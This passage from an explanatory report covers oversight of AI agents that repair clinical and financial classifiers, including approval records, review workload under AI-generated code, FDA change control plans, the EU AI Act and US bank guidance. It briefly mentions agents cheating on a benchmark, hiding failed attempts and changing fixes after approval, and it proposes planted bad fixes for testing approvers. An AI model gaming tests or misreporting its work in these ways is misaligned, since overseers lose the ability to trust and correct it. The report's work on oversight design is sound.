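The approver needs the full list of attempts because a score of 81% means less if it is the best of 20 attempts than if it came from a single attempt. The list can also expose cheating, as the BAITBENCH agents' own records often did. The program that scores the fixes should write the list, since an agent could leave out its failures.

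The subgroup result in this example is too uncertain to rule out a loss of 15 points for patients with a high body mass index. The approver could reject the fix, or accept it on condition that doctors check these patients themselves until more labels arrive. If the record gave only the overall gain of 10 points, the approver would have no reason to consider either option.

The installing program should also accept only the exact files that the person approved. Otherwise the agent could make another improvement after approval, and nobody would have reviewed the deployed version.

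### How review changes when machines write more

A good record is useful only if somebody reads it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at a software company before and after its technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company attributed about 90% of the changes to AI.

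The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load therefore doubled, and review changed as follows:

| Share of all changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
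| An AI system reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

Reviews with comments accounted for nearly all of the fall in human review. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Together, these figures imply that the number of changes with no human review rose roughly ninefold.

A silent approval isn't necessarily careless, because a reviewer may read a good change closely and have nothing to add. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is somewhat reassuring, although developers reverse only the changes whose faults they notice. The share of changes that passed review hardly changed either, but He and colleagues point out that this is a weak measure of quality once review has become more lenient or automatic. The study covers a single company that adopted AI reviewers during the same period,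 so it can't isolate the effect of workload.

He and colleagues also did not measure how often reviewers approved a wrong change, so their results can't show the size of *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. A plausible diagnosis from a repair agent could well encourage this bias, especially if the last ten fixes were good.

The hospital can measure how often its approvers catch bad fixes by showing them fixes it knows are bad. For example, a fix could delete all training patients with a fasting glucose above 154 mg/dL and include a confident explanation about outliers. If an approver rejects 15 of 20 such fixes, the catch rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 51% to 91%. Approvers who know about the test may be more careful than usual, so the true rate could be lower. If 10 of an agent's 100 fixes are bad, an approver who catches 75% of them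 lets two or three through, compared with all ten for an approver who approves everything.

A hospital whose only classifier needs three repairs a year is unlikely to overload its reviewers. A company with 500 models that each need three would have to approve 1,500 repairs a year, or about six every working day. If each takes an hour to review properly, that is most of one person's job. The company would do better to let the agent install the lowest-risk fixes without prior approval, subject to audit, than to have someone glance at every fix.

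### When waiting does more harm than a bad fix

A broken classifier keeps making mistakes while an approver decides. The hospital could instead install the fix at once and remove it if the approver later rejects it. Let g be the number of wrong predictions that a good fix prevents each day, l the number that a bad fix adds, and q the probability that the fix is bad. Installing first is better if

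(1 − q)g > ql, or equivalently q < g/(g + l).

The length of the review drops out of the formula, because a longer review extends both the benefit of a good fix and the harm of a bad one. What matters is the size of the possible gain compared with the possible loss:

| Gain from a good fix | Loss from a bad fix | Install first if the chance of a bad fix is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 points | 50% |
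| 10 points | 30 points | 25% |
| 1 point | 10 points | 9% |

This is a strong argument for letting an agent act without approval in emergencies, even if the agent is often wrong, but a weak one for letting it fine-tune a classifier that already works, because the hospital then loses little by waiting.

The formula assumes that the hospital can remove a bad fix immediately and that all wrong predictions are equally harmful. It also assumes, perhaps optimistically, that the approver judges a fix just as strictly when it is already in service. It leaves out the option of switching the classifier off. After the HbA1c fault, doctors could apply the diagnostic threshold themselves, which would probably be safer than either the broken classifier or an unreviewed fix. A bank that screens card payments in a fraction of a second has no such substitute, so it has a stronger case for automatic repair.

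### Medical devices in the United States

If a manufacturer sells the diabetes classifier as a medical device, it normally needs new authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has also given manufacturers the option of submitting a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. Once FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

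FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024. The current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and keeps the same basic structure. A plan describes the planned changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their likely benefits and risks. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the August edition also covers labelling, quality systems and when a change still needs a new application.

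The December 2024 edition deals with several of the problems that a repair loop creates. FDA recommends that manufacturers:

- keep the test data away from the people and programs that develop the device;
- explain how they will prevent developers from learning too much about test data that they use more than once;
- compare each new version with the original device as well as with the latest version, which helps to prevent a slow decline over many updates;
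- evaluate high-risk subgroups, and say whether they have a plan for restoring an earlier version.

If a change does not meet the plan's criteria, the manufacturer should record the failure and not install the change. The manufacturer may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from the plan, the device generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded", and FDA can seek its seizure or a court order.

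FDA illustrates the policy with hypothetical devices, including a monitor that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms, provided that its sensitivity stays within a fixed margin of the original device's. A retrained model that meets both conditions can go into service without a new application. In another scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. To advertise this ability, the manufacturer has to apply again, because the plan contains no method for testing it.

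FDA staff gave a similar example in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025). Retraining makes an imaging system that highlights possible cancers 20% faster, with statistically equivalent accuracy, and the system's plan allows this change. If the manufacturer then wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, the plan does not cover that change.

### Can an agent that invents fixes follow a plan?

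A repair agent is most useful when it finds a fix that nobody thought of, but a change control plan has to describe the changes beforehand. FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes, each linked to its own test. Under that approach, the fixes for the diabetes classifier would probably fare like this:

| Fix | Could the plan include it? |
|---|---|
| Retrain on recent patients | Yes, with a stated trigger, data source and minimum scores |
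| Convert HbA1c to per cent | Probably, since FDA mentions transformations of inputs |
| Add a column for steroid use | Probably, if the plan names the column |
| Remove training patients with glucose above 154 mg/dL | Only if the plan states this exclusion rule and justifies it |
| Install whatever fix scores highest | No, because it is not a specific change |

H-LLM, which chooses from a narrow menu of fixes, is therefore closer to what a plan can cover than a coding agent that writes a new program for each repair. The FDA is willing to consider changes that software installs automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" for them. Within such limits, an agent could still diagnose the fault freely, choose among the listed fixes and search over permitted settings.

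A plan could also describe a family of fixes instead of single ones. For example, it might allow the agent to convert any of the eight inputs between units on a fixed list, so nobody would have to guess which input will change units. The manufacturer could test every conversion in advance by changing the units in old records and checking that the conversion restores the original predictions. This works because the same test applies to every fix in the family, and it would be much harder for arbitrary code.

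The agent can write up and test a fix that falls outside the plan, but under the rules it usually can't install an important one by itself. The manufacturer must first judge whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If not, documenting the change may be enough. Otherwise, the manufacturer needs a new authorisation and can ask to add the same kind of fix to the plan. The first steroid-related failure might then take months to repair and the next one only days.

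### The EU AI Act

As adopted in 2024, the European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a *substantial modification*. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in its initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in service, changes that the provider specified and documented at the initial assessment don't count as substantial.

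An unplanned fix is therefore not automatically a substantial modification. Converting HbA1c back to per cent restores the input for which the provider designed the classifier, so it probably wouldn't count as one. Retraining without data from some groups of patients might count, if it made the classifier too inaccurate for those groups. If a hospital's own agent substantially modifies a high-risk system that the hospital bought, the hospital takes on the legal duties of a provider.

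The Act's rules on human oversight concern the system in use and do not require a person to approve every update. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them safely.

Most obligations for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and education, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, lists the same new date in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital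 Omnibus on AI has been published*. A diabetes classifier sold as a medical device would probably belong to this later group.

Repairs can also affect whether the rules apply to an older system. Under the 2024 text, high-risk systems on the market before the start date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. The 2026 law clarified which systems qualify. If an agent switches to a different type of model or adds an input, the change might end the exemption, so the approval record should include whether a fix changes the design.

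### Bank supervisors' guidance

American bank supervisors give firms much more freedom. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies in April, replaced guidance from 2011 and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

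Its main standard for reviewers is "effective challenge", which means they should have the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. A reviewer who approves six fixes a day without comment would probably not meet this standard, nor would a second AI agent that only comments on the first agent's work.

Banks normally validate a model before first using it, but the Federal Reserve accepts that an urgent business need may justify using it earlier. The bank should then tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider controls such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. This resembles the policy of installing an emergency fix first and reviewing it afterwards. The Federal Reserve's guidance also has no equivalent of the FDA's list of planned changes, so an agent that invents fixes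 would be easier to accommodate at a bank than at a medical device manufacturer.

The guidance covers AI models other than generative and agentic ones, which the agencies describe as new and rapidly evolving. It therefore applies to a bank's credit-scoring classifier but not to the language-model agent that repairs it. The agencies leave each bank to decide, through its own governance, what controls such an agent needs. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reported in April that the agencies also planned to ask for public information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.
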